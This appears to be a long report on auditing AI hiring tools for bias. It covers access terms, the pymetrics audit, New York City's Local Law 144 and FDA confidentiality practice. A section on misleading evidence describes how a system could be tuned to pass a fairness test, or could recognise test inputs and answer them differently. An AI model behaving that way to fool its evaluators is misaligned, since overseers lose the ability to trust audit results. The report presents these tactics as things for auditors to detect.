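METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. These disclosures are informative because they would differ if the facts did. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that none of the companies had removed important information beyond what the report noted.

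A heavily redacted assessment can still correct a company's public account. Anthropic showed METR the private version of a risk report that it published in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private one, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Without access to the private version, METR would have had much less basis for questioning the public one.

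A hiring vendor has less power to hide the main result, because the city can calculate and publish the 0.72 from its own records. The vendor can more easily hide the explanation, which may rest entirely on documents it controls. The agreement should therefore at least let the city's auditor say, as METR could, what the vendor removed and how much the conclusions depend on it.

### The lack of a common standard

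According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually negotiate these terms one contract at a time, and the public rarely sees them. The AI Evaluator Forum, a new association of evaluation organisations, has tried to set a minimum with AEF-1, a voluntary standard covering the access, independence and transparency that a third-party evaluation needs. In May 2026 Hurel and colleagues still found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to frontier models, and described access decisions as ad hoc and security expectations as inconsistent.

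The city could name AEF-1 in its contract as a minimum, so it wouldn't have to argue every general principle with the vendor. It would still have to write its own list of confidential items, because a general standard can't be used to decide whether the points for a career break are a trade secret.

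## Carrying out the audit and reporting its limits

Once the city, the vendor and the auditor have agreed on access and confidentiality, the work can follow this order:

1. The city appoints an auditor, and one named person takes responsibility for the conclusion.
2. The auditor writes down the questions, the measures, the cut-off and the result that would count as a problem, and gives the city a dated copy before seeing any results.
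3. The vendor states which version and settings the recruiters use, and the auditor checks this.
4. The auditor collects the city's own records first, then the vendor's.
5. The auditor runs the tests and keeps every result, including those that found nothing.
6. The vendor gets ten working days to correct factual errors.
7. The auditor publishes the report.
8. After a fix or a material change, the auditor tests again.

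In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed 58 works on AI audits and found that fewer than half used the word "auditor". Nearly two-thirds described several roles sharing the work, often without making clear who was responsible for the result. If the city left this unclear, its IT department and an outside statistician could each assume that the other had checked the version.

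Setting the measures early stops the auditor from choosing whichever cut-off gives the most favourable ratio. The auditor should base the cut-off on how recruiters actually use the software. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, give the example of hiring software that splits candidates into pages, where those on the first page are far more likely to hear from a recruiter. If the city's software shows 25 applicants per page and recruiters rarely open the second, the cut-off is 25, even if the vendor's manual recommends a different number.

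Lam and colleagues prefer that the company test its own system and the auditor verify the evidence, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation. They argue that this is efficient and that auditors who run their own tests may not be independent enough to judge the results. Most of these researchers work for BABL AI, which sells such audits. In BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), which covers pymetrics, the auditor gives an opinion on the company's assertions about its bias testing, and the company is responsible for the honesty of its documents. Verification can catch a wrong calculation, but it is less likely to catch an undisclosed data set. The city holds its own records, so its auditor should calculate the ratios directly and use verification for matters such as how the vendor cleaned its training data.

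Some auditors object to showing the company a draft at all. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded an auditing firm, told The Markup that she had turned down audits when companies demanded a review before publication (*Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, 2021). A review is worth the risk if the company has a deadline and no veto, because one factual error could discredit the whole report. The auditor can publish a list of the changes made after the company's comments.

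### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who needs a client's next contract has a reason to go easy on that client. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* compares two audits that hiring vendors paid for. The consultancy ORCAA audited HireVue by examining documents about one assessment, and did not analyse the company's data or models itself. University researchers with other sources of income audited pymetrics much more thoroughly, examining code and data. Two cases are too few to show that income made the difference. HireVue also told The Markup that it had not limited ORCAA's access and that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use.

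If the city pays for the audit, the vendor has no influence over the fee, but the city has its own reasons to want a good result. It chose the tool, and a bad ratio could help someone sue it. The manager who bought the tool therefore shouldn't supervise the audit. The city's internal auditor or a council committee could appoint the outside auditor and receive the report.

Brookings recommends paying the auditor before it delivers the results. If the city doesn't want to pay in full for unfinished work, it can pay in stages on fixed dates. It should also ask each candidate auditor what share of last year's income came from the vendor, because a firm that earns a third of its income from one vendor has a strong financial reason not to offend it. Brundage and colleagues would require disclosure of financial relationships and a cooling-off period for people who move between auditing firms and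 the companies they audit.

The auditor shouldn't sell the vendor a repair either, because an auditor who redesigns the scoring will be judging its own work in the re-test. It can explain the fault in enough detail for the vendor to fix it and leave the redesign to someone else.

### The pymetrics audit

In summer 2020, a team from Northeastern University examined the hiring tool that pymetrics sold. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the work, which may have been the first public fairness audit by outsiders with a company's cooperation.

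Pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to the university, paid in full before the team delivered its findings. The contract kept code, data and internal manuals secret but let the team publish unfavourable results. Pymetrics had 30 days to fix any problem before the team could discuss it publicly, a rule borrowed from computer security. The delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but a biased ranking keeps harming applicants during the delay, so the city should hear about a problem at once. In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson published the contract, the budget and a promise not to work for a competitor.

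Before releasing a client's model, pymetrics tested it on a panel of past players, typically over 10,000 people with equal shares from each group, and required an impact ratio of at least 0.8. The audit team received the source code, internal documents and eight notebooks, which are the files data scientists use to build and check a model. One notebook was blank and seven came from real client projects; one of those seven also included the project's data. The audit team did not tell pymetrics which tests it planned to run.

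| Question | Test | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Reading the code | Yes, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups |
| Do the models use demographic data as an input? | Checking the training data | No, and no obvious proxies such as postcodes |
| Could a client get a biased model past the check? | Feeding in manipulated training data | No attempt succeeded |
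| Could pymetrics' own staff release a biased model? | Examining the release process | No software barrier, but a checklist of over 100 questions and a second reviewer |
| Could the handling of missing data make the check misleading? | Filling the gaps by other methods | Gaps differed between groups, but the model still passed |

Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit, subject to limits that they listed. They had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or examine combined groups such as Black women. The audit also did not cover the yearly checks on models already in use or whether the games predict performance at work.

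Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, called the paper a key example of conflicted research. They objected to the funding, the agreed limits on scope and the authorship, since four of the eight authors worked for pymetrics, including its chief executive. Wilson and colleagues say that pymetrics staff neither wrote nor altered the audit's methods or results. The audit team alone wrote a separate final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, though it removed a section on model training at the company's request. Brookings thought well of the audit but pointed out that it gave no bias statistics for finished models.

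The payment and publication terms were sound, and the city could copy most of them. The audit's narrow scope was the bigger problem. The team confirmed that pymetrics ran the check it described on its panel of past players, but said it could not directly verify that the panel resembled the applicants for a given job. Bommasani and colleagues later analysed real applications from 2018 to 2022 and found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions. Both findings can be correct. Nobody yet knows why the disparities arose, but one plausible reason is that the panel differed from the applicants. Another may be the use of the four-fifths rule as a target. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths" Rule*, warn that such tests become easier to game when developers build models to pass them. A model tuned to score just over 0.8 on one set of people could easily fall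 below that when different people apply.

### Four ways evidence can mislead

Wilson and colleagues assumed that pymetrics was acting in good faith. To check that the code they had matched the live system, they watched a data scientist build and release a model. Brookings, however, advises auditors not to assume good faith in general. The checks below take little effort and also catch honest mistakes.

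| Problem | Warning sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor tested a different version from the one in use | The test account and the live tool score the same application differently | Resubmit recent real applications and compare the scores with the city's logs |
| The vendor selected the period or the customers | Gaps in dates or job numbers, or data that starts just after an update | Get the full list, compare it with invoices or the city's records, and draw the sample oneself |
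| Pooled data hide a disparity | A good overall ratio with no breakdown | Recalculate for each job and each version |
| The vendor altered its answers for the auditor | Invented applications do better than similar real ones | Hide old cases among the tests, and send some tests through the live system |

Sixty randomly chosen applications are enough for a first check of whether two versions of a system give the same scores. If 5% of all scores differed between the versions, a sample of 60 would include at least one differing score about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). For the same chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of scores, the auditor needs about 300 applications. Some tools' scores vary slightly from run to run, so only differences larger than that variation count.

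Pymetrics itself picked the projects for the audit sample, five of them at random. Five may be enough to confirm that staff use the same code each time. But if one model in ten had a fault specific to that model, five random picks would miss every faulty model 59% of the time. The auditor should choose the random numbers and sample more projects from each type of job.

Pooling can hide a change over time as well as a difference between jobs. Suppose the tool selects 50% of men all year, but its selection rate for women drops from 50% to 38% after an update at the start of July. With equal numbers of applicants in each half-year, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.88 for the whole year, which looks fine, but 0.76 for the months since the update.

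**Catching altered answers.** Old cases are useful because the city already has the scores the tool gave them before anyone expected an audit. A dishonest vendor could recognise old applications and return the stored scores, so the auditor should change a harmless detail, such as the house number, in half the applications. The city can also open a dummy vacancy in its live account, submit invented applications there, and send the same ones through the test account. This would expose special treatment of the test account, including swapped responses like those in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, unless the vendor also recognised the dummy vacancy.

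A mismatch is more likely to come from a forgotten setting or a recent update than from cheating, so the auditor should ask for a written explanation and repeat the test. If nobody can explain the difference, the auditor should set aside the results from the test account, rely on the city's records and report why.

### When the vendor refuses access

If the vendor won't show the auditor the tool's list of inputs, the auditor should first look for another way to answer the question. *AI 23* takes this approach to financial audits. It is an auditing interpretation (hence "AI") from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets US standards for auditing listed companies. Under it, an auditor who could not watch an inventory count, but satisfied themselves about the inventory by other means, has no significant limitation to report. Similarly, pairs of applications that differ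 only in a career break can show that the tool marks down career breaks, but they can't show what else is on the list.

If important evidence is still missing, a financial auditor has two main options. A qualified opinion, as PCAOB's *AS 3105* (2017) defines it, states that the accounts are sound "except for" a specified matter. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion. According to *Auditors' Reports*, a set of lecture notes for an accounting course, auditors usually issue a qualified opinion when a problem is material but confined, and a disclaimer when a limit on scope is material and pervasive. IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* governs the same choice internationally.

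The missing list of inputs would justify a qualified conclusion, because the city can still calculate the ratio of 0.72 for women in clerical jobs. If the city had no records of its own and the vendor wouldn't confirm the version, the auditor should disclaim a conclusion, because every result might describe some other tool.

These two options give a vendor with bad results an incentive to hide them, because a qualified conclusion does less damage than proof of bias. Brundage and colleagues propose an adverse inference for unjustified refusals, which would reduce that incentive. An adverse inference also goes further than a qualification or a disclaimer, which record only that evidence is missing.

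A refusal is weak evidence of a problem if vendors with nothing to hide would often refuse too. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that the list contains something damaging. If 90% of vendors with a damaging list would refuse, and so would 60% of the others, a refusal raises that chance only to 27%. Now suppose the auditor offers to send one person to read the list under supervision and take no copy. If 90% of vendors with a damaging list would still refuse, but only 10% of the others would, a refusal raises the chance to 69%. These figures are invented, but they show why the auditor should offer the safest form of access before drawing conclusions from a refusal.

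Even then, the vendor may not know of any problem. ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, told The Markup that she most often loses work because companies' lawyers fear that an audit will find a problem they can't fix and that they will lose "plausible deniability". A vendor with that fear is avoiding finding out whether there is a problem. The city has reason to worry about that too, but only concealment is evidence about what the list contains.

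An auditor can reasonably be suspicious when a vendor withholds an item it has, the auditor has asked for it in writing and offered to protect it, the contract grants access, and the vendor gives no reason that fits the request. Suspicion is not reasonable when the vendor never kept the record, or when privacy law or a supplier's contract prevents disclosure. The auditor should also draw inferences only about what the withheld item covers. For example, a refusal to show the tool's inputs is not evidence about its security or the size of a disparity.

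The auditor should therefore report the refusal and how far it weakens the vendor's claims, without presenting a suspicion as a finding. Even without proof, the city can treat the vendor's claim that its inputs are neutral as unsupported and stop using the tool for clerical jobs until the vendor supports that claim with evidence.

### What the report must contain

A published figure can mislead even when it is correct. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, used US Census Bureau survey data to simulate audits that compare ways of making a model fairer and recommend one. Hiding some or all of the race and sex data changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, which looks serious. But rerunning the audit with complete data and different random choices, including which records it sampled, changed the recommendation 53.8% of the time.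 Tomar proposes nine disclosures that would let a reader notice such things:

| Field | What the city's auditor would state | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Candidate set | Every setting or cut-off compared | A change in the options looks like a real effect |
| 2. Criterion and margin | The measure, the threshold and the rule for close results | A recommendation appears without its rule |
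| 3. Equivalence class | Settings that produced identical rankings | A new name looks like a new result |
| 4. Seed floor | How much the result varies when the auditor reruns the audit with complete data | Chance looks like an effect of missing data |
| 5. Realized availability | How many applicants stated their sex and race, and how many did not | Readers take the data's completeness on trust |
| 6. Missingness mechanism | Whether some groups answered less often | A loss of data from one group looks evenly spread |
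| 7. Intersectional gaps | Results for combined groups, such as Black women | A gain for women overall hides a loss for some |
| 8. Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy for the worst-served group and for everybody | Harm to everybody looks like harm to one group |
| 9. Worst-cell identity | Which group does worst, and how often that changes | A shifting result looks stable |

The eighth field matters most when a vendor offers a fix. In Tomar's tests, one method of equalizing error rates narrowed the gap between combined groups by 8.7 percentage points but cut accuracy by 13.3 points, both overall and for the worst-served group. The city will seldom know who was qualified, so its auditor may have to report that accuracy is unknown. The first three fields apply only if the auditor compares alternatives.

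Tomar has not yet tested the standard with the officials who would read such reports, and the standard doesn't cover access or payment. Lam and colleagues would add to the report what the audit covered and left out, a statement on independence, the level of assurance and a summary of the work. The city's report also needs to give the system version and dates, and to list every request the vendor refused, with the vendor's reason.

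A short conclusion for clerical jobs might read:

> The city paid for this audit, and we do no other work for the city or the vendor. Using the city's records, we examined how version 5.1 of the tool ranked applicants for clerical jobs from January to December. It placed 50 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women above the point where recruiters stop reading, an impact ratio of 0.72 (95% interval 0.52 to just under 1). Twelve other applicants, five of them above that point, did not state their sex. Depending on their sex, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.84. In 400 pairs of invented applications, a two-year career break lowered the score by an average of 6 points out of 100. The vendor cited trade secrecy and refused to show us the list of inputs, even under supervision, so we could not determine whether other inputs contribute to the gap, and we give no opinion on its full cause. Except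 for that matter, we conclude that the tool selected women less often than men in this period and that it marks down career breaks. We did not test whether it predicts performance at work. This conclusion expires after 12 months, or earlier if the vendor makes a material change or recruiters change how far down the list they read.

The last paragraph follows a recommendation by Brundage and colleagues that each finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them fails. This conclusion would not cover a new type of job to begin with.

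If the vendor says it has fixed the treatment of career breaks, the auditor can run last year's clerical applications through the new version and recalculate the ratio within days, rather than wait a year for new applicants. The auditor should also write new pairs of applications, because the vendor may have seen the old ones.

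## What New York City's compulsory hiring audits showed

New York City makes employers have their hiring tools audited for bias, but it gives the auditor no right to information from the vendor. Its experience is therefore the best available test of what compulsory audits achieve when nobody has secured access first. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *AEDT FAQ*. (AEDT stands for "automated employment decision tool", the law's name for the software it covers.)

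### What the law requires

Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and the rules that DCWP later added, an employer or employment agency may not use such a tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless it meets these conditions:

- An independent auditor has carried out a bias audit of the tool within the past year.
- The employer has posted a summary of the results on its website, with the date it began using the tool.
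- The employer has given candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days' notice, and has told them which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

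The audit must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, such as Asian women. It need not cover age or disability. If the tool selects people, the auditor reports each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median instead of the selection rate.

A ratio based on the median can miss a large disparity, because few employers interview half their applicants. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and recruiters read only the 200 highest-scoring applications. If 510 men and 490 women score above the median, the published ratio is 0.96. If the top 200 has 130 men and 70 women, the ratio for the applications that recruiters read is 0.54, which the employer doesn't have to publish.

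Local Law 144 sets no limit on the disparities a hiring tool can show. In one worked example in the rules, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". White applicants score above the median at 0.58 times the rate of Hispanic applicants, and Asian women do so at 0.33 times the rate of Hispanic men. An employer could post those figures and keep using the tool without violating the law, though other discrimination laws would still apply. The rules also set no minimum sample size, and the example includes only 12 Asian women.

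An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In an audit of 2,000 applicants, such a group has fewer than 40 people, too few to support a firm conclusion. But in a pooled audit of 500,000, the auditor could leave out a group of 9,000. The summary must give the auditor's reason, as well as the group's size and selection rate, so a careful reader can work out the missing ratio.

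The rules let an auditor use test data when there is too little real data, and give the example of an employment agency that has used its tool for only six months. Cen and Alur point out that making test data requires at least black-box access to the tool, which the law does not guarantee.

### Employers have the duty and vendors have the data

Local Law 144 places no duty on vendors. Wright and colleagues (2024) explain in *Null Compliance* that New York can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. Most employers lease their tools from such companies, which usually do not share the training data.

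DCWP seems to have expected vendors to cooperate. In another of its worked examples, an employer asks its vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives an independent auditor data it has collected from several employers. Vendors have a commercial reason to do this, since a New York employer can't lawfully use a covered tool without an audit. But the vendor can choose what to hand over, unless its contract with the employer limits that choice.

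*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime, partly because it left key terms unclear. According to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), auditors described difficulty getting the data they needed. They also worried that the room for interpretation would let dishonest companies choose favourable data. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how often these problems occurred.

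### How few employers published an audit

Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers, about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

Those figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool wasn't covered, might not know about the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have posted its audit somewhere the students didn't look. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't, an uncertainty the researchers call "null compliance."

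The rules give employers many ways to decide that a tool is exempt. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could therefore use the same software, but only one might need an audit. If the hypothetical city were in New York, it might say that its recruiters make the decisions and the ranking only helps them. That claim would be hard to defend if the recruiters never opened low-ranked applications, but nobody outside the city would know how far down the list they read.

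Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, from July 2023 to early November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 separate audits. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, over 98% of those companies used applicant tracking software. The gap between these figures overstates the number of missing audits, because much of this software may fall outside the law and not every large company hires in New York. Still, it seems unlikely that only 2% of them used a covered tool there.

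### What the published audits contained

Wright and colleagues collected 13 different early audit reports, in which 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. They suspect that employer discretion helps explain these good results, since an employer that expects a bad result has a reason to decide that its tool is exempt or to keep the audit to itself.

In the larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result because a full audit contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for combinations of the two. If 4% of ratios were low and scattered at random, about 60% of audits would contain at least one. The low ratios in the larger collection appeared only when auditors separated people by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

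**Missing demographic data.** In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could be if every unknown applicant belonged to that ratio's group and the tool had selected none of them. They found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants.

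The researchers consider the 70% case unlikely, and neither figure is an estimate of how many tools actually fall below the line. But even 28% is too high for a reader to accept a published ratio of 0.85 without question. The rules don't require employers to publish how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. Requiring that count would add almost no burden and could narrow the range considerably.

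Three-quarters of the reports used real applicants' data, but readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the report. The rules set no minimum share for an employer's own data when an audit pooled data from several employers. Reports on HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably included results from the same underlying analyses, so an applicant who read Burlington's report might have learned very little about Burlington.

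Another 16% of reports used test data, and the researchers couldn't identify the type of data in the remaining 9%. One auditor gave invented applicants scores from a random number generator. With a large enough sample, random scores will be roughly equal across groups however the tool treats real applicants. Another set of test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

The researchers also couldn't find the date the employer began using the tool in 86% of audits, although the law requires it. They couldn't find the type of job in 62%, but the law doesn't require that. In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the official definition because it compares every group with the highest-rated one. The researchers could identify a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of the new reports seemed to reuse data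 from the same period as the old ones.

Some companies nevertheless presented these audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

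### How DCWP enforced the law

In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) had told the City Council that DCWP was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed. She also reported few complaints and described an "education-first approach".

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

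Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the 17 potential violations, which DCWP had not confirmed, concerned the quality of audits, the independence of auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. Both reviews started from lists of companies that had published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The 17 problems therefore came from employers that had at least tried to comply, and the comparison does not show how many others broke the law by publishing nothing.

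The auditors also tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's public information line. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. Applicants would also have struggled to recognize a violation, since a missing notice looks the same whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

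Whether DCWP could have acted without complaints is disputed. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the agency no power to start its own investigations. According to Timko and Schmidt, the state auditors concluded that the agency could enforce the law proactively but rarely did. The law's text supports the auditors because it doesn't require a complaint before enforcement. The law doesn't specifically empower the agency to demand an employer's records, but the commissioner can issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

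DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to fix its handling of complaints, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renewed their audits, and use interviews and demonstrations of tools in its investigations. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the problems the state auditors had identified. Timko and Schmidt expect enforcement to become stricter, which would benefit their firm, DCI Consulting Group, because it sells these audits.

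### What changed in 2026

DCWP's new commissioner, Samuel Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale reports that the agency has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes Levine's autumn 2026 strategy, which emphasises enforcing existing laws. The added money and staff address the lack of resources that DCWP complained of, but Levine's early work has also covered pricing, subscriptions and customer service, so the agency will have to divide its attention between these areas and hiring audits.

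New York City also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which orders a study of how automated tools affect city employees, including how the city hires them. The law sets no deadline for completing the study and doesn't change what Local Law 144 requires.

### Why the law revealed so little

Critics have blamed the narrow definition, the discretion it gives employers, weak enforcement and poor access to data. An employer that decides its tool is exempt never hires an auditor, so better access would not have produced reports from the 373 employers in Wright and colleagues' sample that posted none. The definition and the low risk of punishment more likely explain why those reports are missing.

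While DCWP rarely enforced the law, an employer with a doubtful tool was probably safer not publishing an audit. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, less than a large discrimination claim could cost, and a published audit could help someone bring such a claim. The law gives employers no protection from liability in return for publishing.

Stronger enforcement alone would produce more reports with the same faults. Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small part of what they found to rule violations. An auditor can follow the rules and still pool employers' data, use the median as the cut-off and leave out everyone whose race is unknown.

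Poor access probably contributed to these faults, but the auditors mostly lacked records of real applicants rather than model weights. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider giving auditors something close to white-box access in future laws, but that wouldn't supply the missing demographic data or each employer's real cut-off. A right to each employer's results would be more useful for producing the figures that Local Law 144 requires.

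New York might not be able to require a vendor in another state to provide access, but it could make access a condition of using the tool, as it did with the audit. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend that employers register an audit with DCWP, the enforcing agency, before they use a covered tool, and that the agency keep all audits in one public place. Registration would still miss employers that consider themselves exempt. If those employers had to file a short statement explaining why, DCWP could check their reasons, and employers that filed nothing could no longer say it was because they thought they were exempt.

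The law's defenders can reply that some disclosure is better than none. Before 2023 the public had almost no figures on how commercial hiring tools treated different groups, and it now has 116 audits. More than half of them contain a ratio below 0.8, so employers didn't publish only flattering results. Gerchick and colleagues could expose the missing data only because the rules make employers publish the number of applicants whose demographic group is unknown.

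This defence is sound for researchers and buyers who read the counts, but weaker for applicants, because Wright and colleagues found the reports hard to find and use, and applicants who need a job may have no realistic alternative. A partial audit can also do harm if an employer or vendor presents it as a certificate of fairness. Nobody has shown that the law reduced discrimination, and Wright and colleagues argue that its design makes the effect impossible to measure.

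The hypothetical city can still use the law, because a vendor with customers in New York probably already has one of these audits. The city should check whether the auditor used data from real applicants, how many of them had no recorded race or sex, and whether the cut-off was the median.

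## How medical device regulation handles confidential information

An employer in New York City posts a summary of its bias audit without any official having to read the evidence first, whereas a medical device regulator reviews the evidence before deciding whether a company may sell an AI device. The company shows the regulator far more than it shows any hospital, and the public gets a summary. Such arrangements make sense because, as Brundage and colleagues argue, many details of an AI system are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, so publishing documents can't by itself give outsiders well-founded trust.

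The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, has authorised more than a thousand that use AI. Most of these analyse medical images.

### What the FDA sees and what it publishes

Suppose a company has built software that looks for signs of a collapsed lung in chest X-rays and moves suspicious ones to the top of the radiologist's list. The company would probably apply through the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale. Few devices take the strictest route, premarket approval, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. Slides published by AdvaMed (2023), the device makers' trade association, list 3,759 510(k) submissions to the FDA's device centre in fiscal 2022, compared with 45 applications for premarket approval or for major changes to an approved device.

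The company sends the FDA a description of the software, an analysis of its risks, test records, a list of known bugs, and a study of how well the software detects collapsed lungs in X-rays that weren't used to develop it. The FDA rarely asks for source code, but it does send questions and can pause its review until the company answers them. A company that won't answer can't sell its product. The city has no comparable power over its hiring vendor, which can refuse to answer and sell to another customer.

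| Information | What the FDA gets | What hospitals and the public get |
|---|---|---|
| Design, risk analysis, software tests, known bugs | The documents, before sale | Very little |
| Validation study | Methods and results | Whatever the public summary includes |
| Instructions and labelling | A draft, which it can require the maker to change | The final version |
| Complaints, internal audits, production records | Access during inspections | Usually nothing |
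| Serious malfunctions | A report, normally within 30 days | A public database, without trade secrets |

The maker itself writes the 510(k) summary, and the regulation on its contents doesn't require results for different groups of patients. In a little-known alternative to the summary, the maker can promise to send a copy of its submission, minus trade secrets and patient details, to anyone who asks in writing. FDA's *Device Master Files* explains that for premarket approval, the agency must publish a detailed summary of the safety and effectiveness data behind its decision. This fuller account is mainly available for devices that go through premarket approval, which few AI devices do.

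A device manufacturer can mark documents as confidential, but the FDA decides whether they qualify. The public can obtain the rest of a submission through a Freedom of Information Act request. FDA staff who leak a trade secret commit a crime, so the law protects manufacturers better than most nondisclosure agreements do.

#### After the device is on sale

FDA inspectors can visit a device maker and copy its records. Until February 2026, companies could withhold their internal audits and their audits of suppliers, an exemption meant to encourage candour. The FDA then adopted new quality rules that dropped the exemption. In *Mobley*, Workday's lawyers invoked privilege to keep the company's bias tests from the court. A device maker can still invoke privilege for genuine legal advice, but it can no longer refuse to show an inspector a routine internal audit.

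The maker must also report any death or serious injury that its device may have caused, and any malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions. This system works better for a pump that stops than for an algorithm. If the software misses a collapsed lung, the radiologist may well miss it too, and nobody will suspect the software. If it is slightly less accurate for women, there is no single event to report. A hiring tool would have the same problem, so fault reports couldn't replace regular comparisons of selection rates.

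The FDA has a more useful mechanism for updates, the "predetermined change control plan". A maker that expects to retrain its software can submit a plan listing the intended changes and the tests that each must pass. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without another submission. Makers have been slow to adopt these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, a study of the 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024, found that 16.7% had one.

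### How a supplier can file secrets that its customer never sees

Often the secret belongs to neither the device maker nor the hospital. A company that makes surgical guides may buy its plastic from a supplier that won't disclose the formula to customers. The FDA's solution is the device master file, which works like this:

1. The supplier sends the FDA a file containing the secret, such as a formula, a manufacturing process or study data. The FDA gives the file a number.
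2. The supplier writes its customer a letter that authorises the FDA to refer to that file for a named device.
3. The customer includes the letter in its own submission. It never sees the file.
4. The FDA reads the file together with the submission, and may inspect the supplier. If the file is incomplete or inaccurate, the customer's application can suffer.
5. Before changing the product or the way it makes it, the supplier notifies its customers, because the change could turn their device into something the FDA never approved.

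Once the FDA has approved the customer's device, the supplier can't withdraw its authorisation. A supplier can use one file for many customers. Formlabs, which makes 3D printers, has filed its confidential resin formula and safety data with the FDA. It advertises the files to device companies as a way to save time and money.

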